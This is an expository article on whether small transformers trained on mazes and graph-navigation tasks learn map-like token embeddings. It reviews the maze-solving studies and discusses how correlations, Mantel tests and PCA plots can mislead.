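# Spatial structure in the token embeddings of grid-world and graph-navigation transformers

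## Token embeddings and the kinds of map they can hold

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Large language models are transformers, but researchers also train much smaller ones, with perhaps a few million adjustable numbers (parameters), from scratch on puzzles to find out what such networks learn. In spatial puzzles, the network receives a maze or a graph (a set of points, called nodes, with edges that join some pairs of them) and has to output a route from one place to another. Each place has its own arbitrary token, but after training, the vectors that represent these tokens often resemble a map, in that places close together in the maze or graph have similar vectors. It is less clear how much of this resemblance comes from learning about space in general, and how much comes from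 the particular puzzles, text formats and statistics that researchers chose.

### From a maze cell to a vector

*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) presents a software package that turns mazes into text. In its main format, each cell is a single token, so the cell in row 2, column 3 of a five-by-five maze, counting from zero, is the token "(2,3)". The network receives only the token's entry number in the vocabulary, not the digits 2 and 3. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens, with one entry per cell plus some markers for the parts of a puzzle. The package lists (2,3) as its thirteenth cell and the right-hand neighbour, (2,4), as its eighteenth. It also offers a format with separate tokens for row and column. In that format (2,3) and (2,4) share their row token before any training starts, so using it is a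 rather different experiment.

If the cell (2,3) is entry *k* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, it corresponds to a one-hot vector of *V* numbers, all zero except for a one in position *k*. The network multiplies this vector by its embedding matrix, *W*<sub>E</sub>, which has *V* rows and *d* columns, and the product is row *k*. That row is the token embedding of (2,3), a list of *d* learned numbers that stays the same in every prompt. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) used *d* = 512 for mazes on a seven-by-seven lattice. With 512 dimensions for 49 cells, every cell could have had a direction at right angles to all the others, so lack of room does not force cells to share directions in a network like that.

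The embedding is only where the computation starts. In the notation of Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, it is the initial hidden state *h*<sup>0</sup>, and each layer adds a correction to it:

*h*<sup>*i*+1</sup> = *h*<sup>*i*</sup> + *F*<sup>*i*</sup>(*h*<sup>*i*</sup>)

The correction includes attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. After one layer, the vector at (2,3) can therefore depend on everything before it in the prompt, and two occurrences of (2,3) in different mazes end up with different hidden states although both began with the same row of the embedding matrix. Spies and colleagues also found attention heads in the first layer that gather information about two connected cells at the semicolon that follows them. The semicolon's embedding doesn't contain this information, because it is the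 same in every maze.

The last matrix in the network is the unembedding, *W*<sub>U</sub>, with *d* rows and *V* columns. The inner product of the final hidden state with the column for (2,4) is the score, or logit, of (2,4) as the next token, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. So (2,3) has two learned vectors, one for when it is an input and one for when it is a possible output. Some designs use a single matrix for both, *W*<sub>U</sub> = *W*<sub>E</sub><sup>T</sup>, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 language models with up to 4 billion parameters tie the two matrices, while those with 8 billion or more do not.

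Tying the input and output matrices matters when looking for a map because the shared matrix can resemble an output matrix more than an input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B, an open language model, by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. After the best linear alignment, the tied matrix had a mean similarity of 0.719 with the untied run's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. Early in training, the output side supplies most of the gradient, the signal that changes the weights. In the untied run, the input vectors had barely moved after 20,000 steps (similarity 0.87 with their starting values, against about 0.56 for the output vectors). The comparison is imperfect because the two runs used different versions of the training text. Better evidence is that the tied matrix's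 bias toward the output matrix shrank when the researchers scaled up the input gradients. Lee and colleagues found a compatible pattern in the Llama 3 models with separate matrices, where the relative arrangement of tokens was similar across model sizes in the unembedding but not in the embedding.

In a maze network that uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, a map in that matrix may come more from its role in predicting cells than from its role in representing them as input. This is an extrapolation from models with a billion or more parameters trained on ordinary text, and the proportions could well differ in a network with a few dozen cell tokens.

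### Why a new network has no map

The one-hot vectors for any two cells are at right angles and exactly √2 apart. The embedding matrix starts out as random numbers, and random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles too. Their cosine similarity averages zero and typically deviates from it by about 1/√*d*, or 0.04 when *d* is 512. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, point out that sequence models have this near-orthogonality by design. Before training, the embeddings of adjacent cells such as (2,3) and (2,4) are as unrelated as those of any other two tokens.

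Suppose someone swaps the vocabulary entries of (2,4) and (0,0) throughout the training data. Training should go just as well and yield the same kind of map with the two labels exchanged, because the random starting matrix favours neither arrangement and nothing in the architecture depends on entry numbers. Any layout that appears must therefore come from the data. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) rely on this in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* when they describe the spatial structure of their embeddings as emergent.

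The argument does not carry over to general-purpose language models. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) presents mazes in much the same format to such models, but they had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text containing numbers. If their vectors for 2, 3 and 4 lay in order, that would be poor evidence that they had learned anything from mazes.

### Two kinds of task

A maze puzzle comes as one line of text. Without its markers, and with most of the connections left out, a short one looks like this:

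(2,4)–(2,3); (4,4)–(3,4); (3,4)–(2,4); … origin (2,3), target (4,4), path (2,3) (2,4) (3,4) (4,4)

Each maze is written as a list of open connections, followed by the two ends of the route and then the route itself, which the network has to produce at test time. By default, the package shuffles the order of the connections but keeps the two cells of each connection together. Many of the mazes come from randomised depth-first search, an algorithm that carves passages until exactly one route joins any two cells. Neighbouring cells on the lattice (the grid without walls) can therefore be many steps apart in the maze. In a sample maze from Ivanitskiy and colleagues' description of the package, (2,3) opens only onto (2,4). Its left-hand neighbour, (2,2), is eleven steps away, and the cell directly above, (1,3), is fifteen steps away.

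Path-finding in an abstract graph dispenses with rows and columns. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, give this example:

goal: X2 X4 X3 X6 X2 p1

The route runs from the start node, X4, through X3 and X6 to the goal, X2, and the closing p1 means that a path exists. The graph's edges are one-way and never form a loop. "Near" can only mean graph distance here, the number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes.

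### What stays the same from prompt to prompt

Token embeddings do not depend on context, so they can hold only what is true of a place in every prompt, or at least on average over prompts. This limit distinguishes three situations that otherwise seem similar.

In the basic task of Khona and colleagues, all the training sequences come from one fixed graph, which no prompt describes. The network has to store this graph in its parameters, so researchers call it an in-weights graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues use a simpler version in which a training example can be as short as a node followed by one of its neighbours. Embeddings can store the whole layout of such a graph by reflecting how close its nodes are to each other (geometric memory). A network could instead keep arbitrary embeddings and store the links in a separate lookup table (associative memory).

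The mazes share a fixed lattice, but their walls change. A five-by-five lattice has 40 pairs of adjacent cells, and a maze with a single route between any two cells opens 24 of them. An adjacent pair is therefore directly connected in three mazes out of five on average, while a non-adjacent pair never is. Token embeddings can capture this regularity, but they cannot encode whether a wall separates (2,3) from (2,2) in a particular maze, because each cell has the same embedding in every maze. In their study of maze-solving networks, Ivanitskiy and colleagues likewise distinguish closeness on the shared lattice, which the embedding can reflect, from the topology of a given maze, which has to come from the context.

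Some studies use in-context graphs, in which the node names are rearranged for every prompt. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, relabelled the graph in each example with node numbers drawn from 100 possible values and listed the edges in random order. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes networks trained on a million randomised four-by-four grids, whose nodes have two-letter names such as "aq" and "px". *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tests language models on small grids of common nouns and redraws the placement of the nouns in each of 200 trials. A name such as "aq" can be in a corner in one prompt and in the middle in the next. If every placement is equally likely, each name is next to every other name equally often, so an embedding has no position to record and any map has to form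 in the hidden states.

That limit applies to the names of places. The grids in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* also have tokens for north, south, east and west, which mean the same in all one million grids, so their embeddings could record that a step north reverses a step south. The limit also doesn't mean that the network must fail at the task. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, replaced ordinary names with random three-letter strings in puzzles about family trees and other relations. The embeddings of such strings are unlikely to contain those relations, but sufficiently large language models still worked out relationships that the prompt left unstated.

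Khona and colleagues also test a mixed case, in which a set of small graphs stays fixed but each prompt chains some of them together differently. Embeddings could store the connections within each small graph, but not the links between graphs, which change from prompt to prompt.

### Four things "spatial structure" can mean

"Spatial structure" in a network's embeddings has at least four meanings in this field, and a small example shows how much they differ. The example is a five-by-five grid in which every passage is open except along one wall. The wall runs between columns 2 and 3, from the bottom row upwards, and leaves a gap only in row 0. The grid stays the same throughout training, so the embeddings could in principle store all of it. Some other cells compare with (2,3) as follows.

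| Cell | Distance ignoring the wall | Graph distance | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 0 | 0 | up, down, right |
| (2,4) | 1 | 1 | up, down, left |
| (0,3) | 2 | 2 | down, left, right |
| (2,2) | 1 | 5 | up, down, left |
| (2,0) | 3 | 7 | up, down, right |

*Near neighbours are similar.* This is a weak property, requiring only that cells with an open passage between them have more similar embeddings than other pairs. For example, each cell's embedding could be the sum of a unit vector unique to that cell and one unit vector for each of its open passages, shared with the cell on the other side. If all 61 vectors (25 for cells and 36 for passages) are at right angles, the inner product of two different cells' embeddings is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. The embedding of (2,3) is then similar to that of its neighbour (2,4), but its inner product is 0 both with (0,3), two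 steps away, and with (2,0), seven steps away.

*Similarity falls with graph distance.* Similarity must follow the order of graph distance over the whole range, so (2,4) must be most similar to (2,3), then (0,3), then (2,2), and least similar to (2,0). A strict version of this property implies the neighbour property, but the embeddings just described have the neighbour property without this one.

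*Coordinates can be read off linearly.* In this kind of map, one fixed weighted sum of the embedding's entries gives a cell's row, and another gives its column. The weights must also work for cells that weren't used to fit them, because with more dimensions than cells, a linear formula can fit any labels, even on random vectors. Embeddings containing only the row and column numbers would pass this test perfectly, but they would place (2,2) and (2,4) equally close to (2,3), regardless of the wall. Coordinates can also be readable when similarity shows no spatial structure. If a large random number is added as a third entry to each of these embeddings, the same weighted sums still work, but the distances between vectors are mostly noise.

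*Places with the same legal moves are similar.* The set of legal moves at a place is its affordance. An embedding could have four entries, one for each direction, each set to 1 if that move is open. It would give (2,3) the same vector as (2,0), the most distant cell in the table, and a different vector from its neighbour (2,4). A network that only has to output a legal next move might need no other structure.

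On a grid without walls, graph distance equals Manhattan distance (the number of rows plus columns between two cells), so embedding similarity that falls with distance and readable coordinates tend to occur together and are easy to confuse. An abstract graph has no coordinates to read. Published claims differ accordingly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report a short-range link between embedding distance and lattice distance in their maze networks, which is closest to neighbour similarity. Noroozizadeh and colleagues define geometric memory as requiring closeness over many steps.

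### When a map would be an artefact

An artefact here is a structure, or apparent structure, that disappears when an experimenter changes something other than the places and their connections. A map is an artefact of the task if it forms only when the network is trained to produce routes, and never when it just memorises edges. It is an artefact of the data format if it disappears when the same graph is written in another format. It is an artefact of the measurement if vectors that lack the structure, such as those of an untrained network, would get the same score.

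Co-occurrence, meaning how often two tokens appear near each other in the training sequences, is the difficult case. A text that describes a graph has to connect the tokens of neighbouring places somehow, so a critic could not dismiss the map just by showing that it comes from co-occurrence. The critic would need a second text that describes the same graph with different co-occurrences and produces no map or a different one.

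A general result would hold across tasks, data formats and measurements for any graph or lattice that stays fixed during training. In-context graphs can't provide counterexamples, because they give the embeddings no fixed layout to store, and a map found only in the hidden states wouldn't support the result. The remaining question, which has a definite answer at least in principle, is whether next-token training reliably gives the embeddings one of the four structures, and which one, when the layout is constant and the tokens start out unrelated, or whether this happens only with certain objectives, data formats and scoring methods.

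## Coordinate tokens in maze-solving transformers

In December 2023, Ivanitskiy and colleagues published an early report of spatial structure in the embeddings of maze-solving transformers. They trained small networks from scratch and found that cells close together on the lattice tended to have similar token embeddings. They had more or less expected this. In an earlier project post, *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, they had argued that a maze network should encode closeness in its embeddings, and had taken networks that jump over walls as a sign that it does. The 2023 paper is mostly about hidden states and attention heads, and covers the embedding result in one paragraph and a figure, with further plots in an appendix.

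### The two networks

Both networks read the text format described above. Each connection in the list consists of four tokens: a cell, a connector symbol, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. Either cell can come first. A 6×6 maze with exactly one route between any two cells has 35 connections, so its list is 140 tokens long. If a pair of neighbouring cells is missing from the list, there is a wall between them. The path lists its cells in order, with no tokens between them.

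The team trained the first network, "hallway", on three million mazes without forks, in which no cell has more than two open connections. After choosing a direction at the start, hallway only had to follow a corridor. The second network, "jirpy", was trained on five million mazes of varying sizes with many forks, and had to choose the right branch at each one. Hallway's embeddings have 128 entries and jirpy's have 256.

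The paper's main text lists about 1.2 million parameters for the hallway model and about 9.6 million for the jirpy model, but the appendix table swaps the two numbers. The main text is right, because a standard transformer layer has about 12*d*² weights, or 1.2 million for hallway's six layers and 9.4 million for jirpy's twelve. The team's conference poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, also lists the larger number for jirpy.

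Jirpy solved mazes more accurately than hallway, the network whose embeddings illustrate the finding in the main text. On new 6×6 mazes with forks, jirpy produced exactly the right route 82.4% of the time and hallway 24.2%. Hallway reached the target in 94.5% of these mazes, but only 37.5% of its routes avoided crossing walls. On mazes without forks, the kind it had trained on, the figure was still only 54.3%.

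### The result and the evidence for it

For pairs of cells *a* and *b*, Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared the Manhattan distance on the lattice with the Manhattan distance between the two embeddings, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all entries:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) − *E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*b*)|

After training, embedding distance was correlated with lattice distance, but only for short distances. The evidence for the hallway model is a plot of embedding distance against lattice distance and a set of shaded grids showing how far every other cell's embedding is from a chosen cell's. The appendix has the same kinds of plot for the jirpy model.

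The text gives no correlation coefficient and omits where the trend stops and how many pairs go against it, so "short distances" is hard to interpret. A 6×6 lattice has 630 pairs of cells, of which 158 are one or two steps apart and 332 are three to five steps apart. If the correlation held only up to distance two, it would cover about a quarter of the pairs, and a coefficient over all 630 might be quite low even if immediate neighbours stood out sharply.

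There is also no shuffled control, which would repeat the comparison after randomly reassigning the embeddings to cells. This gap seems less serious. If the 128 entries of each vector were independent random numbers from the same normal distribution, the distance between any two embeddings would be about the same wherever their cells were on the lattice, with a standard deviation of around 7% of the mean. Random initialization alone is therefore unlikely to produce a visible trend around many different cells.

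The lack of a causal test is a bigger problem. Nobody on the team altered the embeddings to see whether the routes changed, so hallway's later layers may not use the arrangement at all.

The abstract of a companion paper, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), covers the representation of maze structure and the attention heads but does not mention embeddings. According to the team's poster, the code and trained networks are on GitHub. A few lines of code would be enough to compute the missing coefficient from the embedding matrix.

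### What shuffling the list leaves in place

Ivanitskiy and colleagues argue that the closeness of tokens in the text is not enough to explain the result, because the list of connections is in random order. This argument has some force against one explanation, that cells two or three steps apart regularly occur near each other in the text. They would if the list were sorted, since the pair (0,0)–(0,1) might come just before (0,1)–(0,2), but shuffling removes that regularity.

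However, the two cells of each pair stay together, and they are always neighbours on the lattice. A 6×6 maze with one route between any two cells opens 35 of the lattice's 60 edges, so two given neighbours appear as a pair in about 58% of such mazes on average. Two cells that aren't neighbours can also appear two tokens apart, across a semicolon, when their pairs are consecutive in the list, but for any two given cells this happens in only about one in 20 mazes. So even a count of how often two cells appear two tokens apart, ignoring the symbol between them, would be about twelve times higher for neighbours than for other cells.

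Recovering the whole lattice this way takes very little data. If all 60 edges were equally likely to be open, ten mazes would together include every edge with a probability of about 99%. Hallway's mazes have fewer connections because they have no forks, but there were three million of them. With only ten connections per maze on a 6×6 lattice, the average edge would still appear half a million times.

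The path is a second source of the same information, and shuffling doesn't affect it. Consecutive cells in a path are always neighbours. Two cells *k* tokens apart in a path are also at most *k* steps apart on the lattice, so paths carry some information about closeness beyond immediate neighbours, which the list alone provides less directly.

The team's earlier post more accurately describes the network as having to infer the structure from the input sequences, because each cell has its own learned vector. Closeness in those sequences remains the obvious candidate explanation for the map. Showing that it is sufficient would take a separate argument about how next-token training turns such regularities into similar vectors.

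### Predicting the list and predicting the path

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, the loss for hallway covered every token of the sequence, while the loss for jirpy covered only the path and its markers.

Hallway therefore had to predict the connections in the list. After (2,3) and a connector, the next token could only be one of the four lattice neighbours of (2,3). Because the list is in random order, the earlier text usually gives little indication of which one. Without information about the lattice, a network that gave equal probability to all 36 cells of a 6×6 maze would have a loss of ln 36, or about 3.6, at this point. Giving equal probability to only the possible neighbours lowers the loss to ln 4, about 1.4, or less at the edge of the lattice. Hallway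 could lower its loss a lot by storing the lattice in its weights, for example in the embeddings.

Training gave jirpy no such incentive, because its predictions in the list did not count. It did have to predict paths, where each step goes to a neighbouring cell. But the list has already named the open neighbours by then, so jirpy could in principle look them up through attention without storing the lattice. A map in jirpy's embeddings would therefore be more surprising than one in the other model's, and more informative about navigation.

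We can conclude little from the published figures. The paper describes the short-distance correlation in general terms and illustrates it with hallway. It includes plots for jirpy too, but gives no coefficient for them and doesn't compare them with hallway's. A clear trend in jirpy's plot would be evidence that a network can form the map without having to predict the list. It would not show whether the map came from the list or the path, because jirpy still received the lists as input. The loss on a path token also changes the embeddings of cells in the list, because attention carries information from the list to the path and the gradient flows back the same way. A difference between the two plots would be even harder to interpret, since the networks also differ in size, number of training examples and kind of maze.

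A cleaner experiment would train one architecture on one set of mazes twice, once with each loss. Newer versions of the library also allow the path format to vary. According to understanding-search's *docs for maze-dataset v1.4.1* (understanding-search is the team's name on GitHub), a path can now include every cell or only the forking points. Consecutive cells in a path of forking points are often not neighbours. If a network trained with loss only on such paths still developed a map of the lattice, predicting neighbouring cells could hardly be the main cause, although the network would still receive the pairs in the list as input.

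### The lattice but not the walls

Since the walls change from maze to maze, the embeddings can reflect only the lattice that all the mazes share and, at most, how often each passage is open. Attention heads can use the layout of a particular maze because they work on the prompt, which lists its connections. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a head in the hallway model that mostly attends to cells one open step away from the current position.

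The team's better-known result is about decoding walls from hidden states. They fitted linear probes to jirpy's hidden state at the marker that opens the path, the last token before the network starts its answer. They used one probe for each cell, direction and layer. Each probe predicts a wall if a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries exceeds 0.5. A 6×6 maze needs 144 probes per layer, all applied to the same vector of 256 numbers. The probes were most accurate at layer 2, where they reconstructed sample mazes with a few missing or added walls.

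Across many training runs, probe accuracy rose above 90% in the networks that solved mazes well and from which probes could decode the maze. It never exceeded 80% in networks that performed poorly. For comparison, a rule that always predicts a wall at the outer boundary and an open passage everywhere else would be right about 65% of the time on 6×6 mazes with a single route between any two cells. The best probes therefore extracted substantial information about the particular maze, which no token embedding could have contained.

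Hallway has the spatially arranged embeddings but did not develop a clear linear representation of the walls. Evidently, spatial structure in the embeddings does not show that a network also builds a map of the maze it is given. Knowing when each kind of structure appeared during training might have clarified how they are related. The team tracked the probes during training and found that jirpy's wall representation improved most when its maze-solving did, but they did not publish a similar curve for the embeddings.

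### How later maze networks store connections

The follow-up by Spies and colleagues appeared in December 2024 and was a poster at an ICLR 2025 workshop on world models. Its two networks, Stan and Terry, are larger than the earlier ones and much better at mazes, solving 96.6% and 94.3% of them. They trained on complete 5×5 mazes and sparser 6×6 ones, both placed in a 7×7 lattice. The main difference is that Stan learns a vector for each position in the text, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which represents relative positions by rotating vectors.

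Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find where the models represent the maze's connections. These auxiliary networks rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. At the semicolon after each connection, Terry has one feature that represents that connection. Stan has a feature specific to the connection and a general one that is active for every connection.

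The researchers then switched features on and off. Switching on the feature for an absent connection let Terry take a route through what had been a wall. Adding connections worked more reliably than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals always failed, because the test required a longer list than Stan could handle. These experiments provide causal evidence, which the 2023 study lacked, but only about hidden states. Earlier attempts to steer maze networks along the directions found by linear probes may have failed because, in a network like Stan, moving along a single direction would also disturb the general feature.

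The first-layer heads that gather each connection at its semicolon multiply the token embeddings of the two cells by a matrix and add the results. For Stan, the vectors computed in this way closely matched the connection features from the autoencoder, once the researchers had allowed for the general feature. A network could store connections this way even if its embeddings were completely arbitrary and did not encode a map. A 7×7 lattice has 84 pairs of neighbouring cells, and if the 49 cell embeddings were all nearly at right angles to one another, the 84 sums would still be easy to tell apart.

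Stan does have one striking spatial pattern that goes back to the tokens. If the lattice is coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's first-layer heads attends mainly to cells of one colour and two others mainly to cells of the other. Every connection joins one cell of each colour, so these heads can split the two cells between them whichever comes first. The scores behind this preference come from fixed vectors for the semicolon and the cells, so Stan must have stored the colouring in its weights. It is far from clear that the cell embeddings themselves are arranged by colour, because with 512 dimensions for 49 cells, the matrix that computes the scores could pick out any set of cells from arbitrary embeddings. If they were arranged by colour, neighbouring cells would differ in that respect, whereas one would expect a map based on closeness to make them similar. The pattern was much fainter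 in Terry.

Stan's parameter count also suggests that its input and output embeddings are not tied. The published total of 19,225,660 is exactly what a standard network of this shape has with 60 tokens (49 cells and 11 markers) and separate input and output matrices. A shared matrix would reduce the total by 30,720. Any map in Stan's input embeddings would therefore not be a by-product of using the same matrix to predict cells. But Spies and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of embedding distance with lattice distance for Stan, so whether it has such a map is unknown.

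### Later measurements of other vectors

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have remeasured the coordinate embeddings of a maze-trained transformer. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, from April 2026, repeats the claim that embedding layers learn spatial structure. It credits the claim to a paper by Nolte and colleagues, although its wording closely follows the conclusion of the 2023 study. Its own experiments score commercial language models' answers to maze problems. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* looks for coordinates in the hidden states of grid-navigation networks rather than their token embeddings.

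Some recent maze studies report correlation coefficients, but for vectors other than token embeddings. *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.90 between distances in the maze and distances between a network's internal vectors. That network is a graph convolutional network, which mixes each cell's vector with those of its neighbours, so some similarity between neighbours is built in. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) compared learned embeddings of maze states with the number of steps between them. For pairs at most eight steps apart, the rank correlation was 0.95 at the shortest planning horizon and 0.57 at the longest. These embeddings depend on the horizon as well as the place, so they are not token embeddings either. However, the study treats near and far pairs separately, and doing the same would have made the 2023 result much easier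 to assess.

The closest parallel comes from outside mazes. In *Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space* (2025), a transformer had to work out the positions of points on a grid, and its fixed embeddings for those points came to form a 10×10 grid. This makes the maze finding more believable because it also concerns token embeddings in a transformer. But the task there is to identify positions, so training directly encourages the network to learn them.

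## How spatial structure in embeddings is measured

The spatial trend in the hallway model's embeddings is reported without a coefficient, and a coefficient alone would be limited evidence of a map. Researchers use at least seven measures of spatial structure. These measures respond to different properties, and an embedding with very little map-like structure can score well on several of them.

To compare the measures, take a 7×7 lattice without walls. It has 49 cells, 84 pairs of neighbours and graph distances of up to 12 steps. Each cell's embedding has 128 entries, as in hallway. Four artificial embeddings of this lattice are useful as test cases:

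- The random embedding draws every entry independently from the same normal distribution.
- The neighbours-only embedding has vectors of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 between neighbours and 0 between all other cells.
- The fading embedding also has vectors of length 1, but cosine similarity halves with every step: 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 at two steps, 0.125 at three, and so on.
- The coordinate embedding has a cell's row and column numbers in two entries and zeros in the other 126.

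Vectors with the cosines of the neighbours-only and fading embeddings exist, and they fit in 49 of the 128 dimensions. All the scores below for the four embeddings follow from these definitions.

### Correlating two sets of distances

The most direct measure compares two lists of numbers, one for distances in the graph and one for distances between embeddings. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. For every pair of cells *a* and *b*, it takes the graph distance *d*(*a*, *b*) and an embedding distance such as

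*D*(*a*, *b*) = ‖*x*<sub>*a*</sub> − *x*<sub>*b*</sub>‖

and computes the correlation *r* between them over all 1,176 pairs.

The usual significance test for *r* assumes independent observations, and these pairs are not independent. Each cell belongs to 48 of them, so moving a single vector changes 48 distances at once. If the pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.06 would already be significant at the 5% level, which is far too generous for 49 cells. The Mantel test avoids the assumption by shuffling the cells instead of the pairs. It reassigns the 49 vectors to the cells at random, recomputes *r*, and repeats this perhaps 9,999 times. The p-value is

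*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with *r* at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Biologists often use the test to check whether populations that live farther apart also differ more genetically. *Clonality, spatial structure, and pathogenic variation in Fusarium fujikuroi from rain-fed rice*, for example, applied it to ten populations of a rice fungus and found no good evidence of a link (*p* = 0.193).

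A significant result shows only that the embeddings are related to position in some way. The neighbours-only embedding's correlation of 0.45 with graph distance would easily be significant, even though its vectors do not distinguish a cell two steps away from one on the far side of the lattice.

Differences in vector length can produce a correlation of the same size even if the embeddings contain no map of the grid. A corner cell is on average 6.1 steps from the other cells, while the central cell is only 3.5. Suppose that all 49 vectors are at right angles to each other and that their squared lengths rise linearly with this average. The squared distance between two vectors is then the sum of their squared lengths, and its correlation with graph distance is again about 0.45. Such differences in length are plausible, since corner cells have fewer neighbours and probably appear less often in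 the training text. The Mantel test doesn't detect this problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and position. Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared unscaled vectors, but the trend they found was confined to short distances, which length alone would not obviously produce.

### Distances that level off

In the fading embedding, neighbouring cells are 1.00 apart, cells two steps apart are at a distance of 1.22, those three steps apart at 1.32 and those four steps apart at 1.37. The distance barely increases after that. Opposite corners, twelve steps apart, are at 1.41, which is √2, the distance between any two unit vectors at right angles. In the coordinate embedding, by contrast, neighbours are 1 apart and opposite corners are 8.5 apart.

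Levelling off is expected if training mainly pulls together the vectors of places that occur together. Token embeddings start out nearly at right angles, so a pair that training doesn't move stays at the plateau. A pair goes beyond the plateau only if something pushes its vectors apart until their cosine similarity is negative.

Strictly speaking, similarity in the fading embedding falls with graph distance over the whole range, and a rank correlation would be perfect. A trained network will not be that clean, however. Random vectors in 128 dimensions have cosine similarities that deviate from zero by about 0.09. Adding independent noise of that size to every pair's similarity changes the picture (the signs here are reversed, so that a positive value means that similarity falls with distance):

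| Pairs | Number | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 steps apart | 402 | 0.83 |
| 6 to 12 steps apart | 406 | 0.06 |
| All pairs | 1,176 | 0.66 |

Nearly all of the 0.66 correlation over all pairs comes from the closest pairs. For the most distant third, the embedding is almost no help in telling six steps from twelve, so the overall correlation is not good evidence of a map of the whole lattice. To support a claim of more than local structure, a study should report the correlation separately for different ranges of distance. Ecologists and geneticists do this with an autocorrelogram, a plot with one coefficient for each range, and the rice-fungus study includes one alongside its Mantel test.

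### Principal components and the horseshoe

Embeddings are most often visualised by plotting their first two or three principal components. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean vector from all 49 embeddings and finds the direction in which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. If *X* is the 49×128 matrix of centred embeddings, the positions in the plot come from the leading eigenvectors of *XX*<sup>T</sup>, the 49×49 table of inner products, so the plot adds no information to the pairwise similarities.

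PCA finds the directions with the most variance, so even for random embeddings the first two components contain about 10% of the variance, compared with about 4% for two directions picked in advance. For the fading embedding, the first two components contain 19%. They are a wave across the rows and a wave across the columns, or two mixtures of these, because the two waves are equally strong.

The plot of the fading embedding looks like a grid in the middle of the lattice but folds back on itself towards the edges. Measured from the centre in suitable units, cell (2,2) is at (0.59, 0.59) and cell (1,1) is farther out at (0.78, 0.78), but the corner cell (0,0) is at (0.52, 0.52), closer to the centre than either. Reading coordinates off this plot would therefore put the corner next to cell (2,2), which is four steps away on the lattice.

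Statisticians have known the one-dimensional version of this for decades as the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed it after finding two horseshoes, one per party, in a plot of 401 members of the US House of Representatives based on 669 votes. Their model places legislators at equal intervals on a line from 0 to 1. If the exact distances between them were known, multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA, would put them back on a straight line. The model instead uses the dissimilarity

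*P*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − exp(−|*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub>|)

which is accurate for close pairs and flattens out for distant ones. Diaconis and colleagues proved that the two leading components are then approximately sin(3.67(*x* − ½)) and cos(6.39(*x* − ½)). The first rises along most of the line, while the second rises to a peak in the middle and falls again, so plotting one against the other bends the line into an arc. The order of the legislators along the arc is right. The bend comes from the method and has no political meaning.

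Geneticists have misread such patterns before. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) revisits well-known maps of human gene frequencies, in which the principal components formed gradients and sinusoidal waves across continents. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) points out that similarity in gene frequencies between nearby places is enough to create periodic shapes, which can be mistaken for traces of particular ancient migrations.

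On a lattice without edges, if the similarity of two cells depends only on the displacement between them, the eigenvectors of the similarity table are waves, whatever the similarities are. Only the strength of each wave depends on how similarity changes with distance. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives this kind of result for physical systems, relating the components to the lattice's wave vectors and their strengths to a Fourier transform of the data. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, conclude for neuroscience that it is risky to infer where data came from using its principal components, because very different data sets can have much the same components.

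Noroozizadeh and colleagues give a similar warning about their own three-dimensional plots of node embeddings. In their example, the nodes of a path have the vectors (1,1,0,0,…), (0,1,1,0,…), (0,0,1,1,…) and so on. Each vector is similar to those of its immediate neighbours and orthogonal to all the others, yet a plot could still appear to show a global layout, partly produced by the plotting method. PCA has this effect here because the matrix of inner products, with 2 on its diagonal and 1 for neighbours, has eigenvectors that are smooth waves along the whole path.

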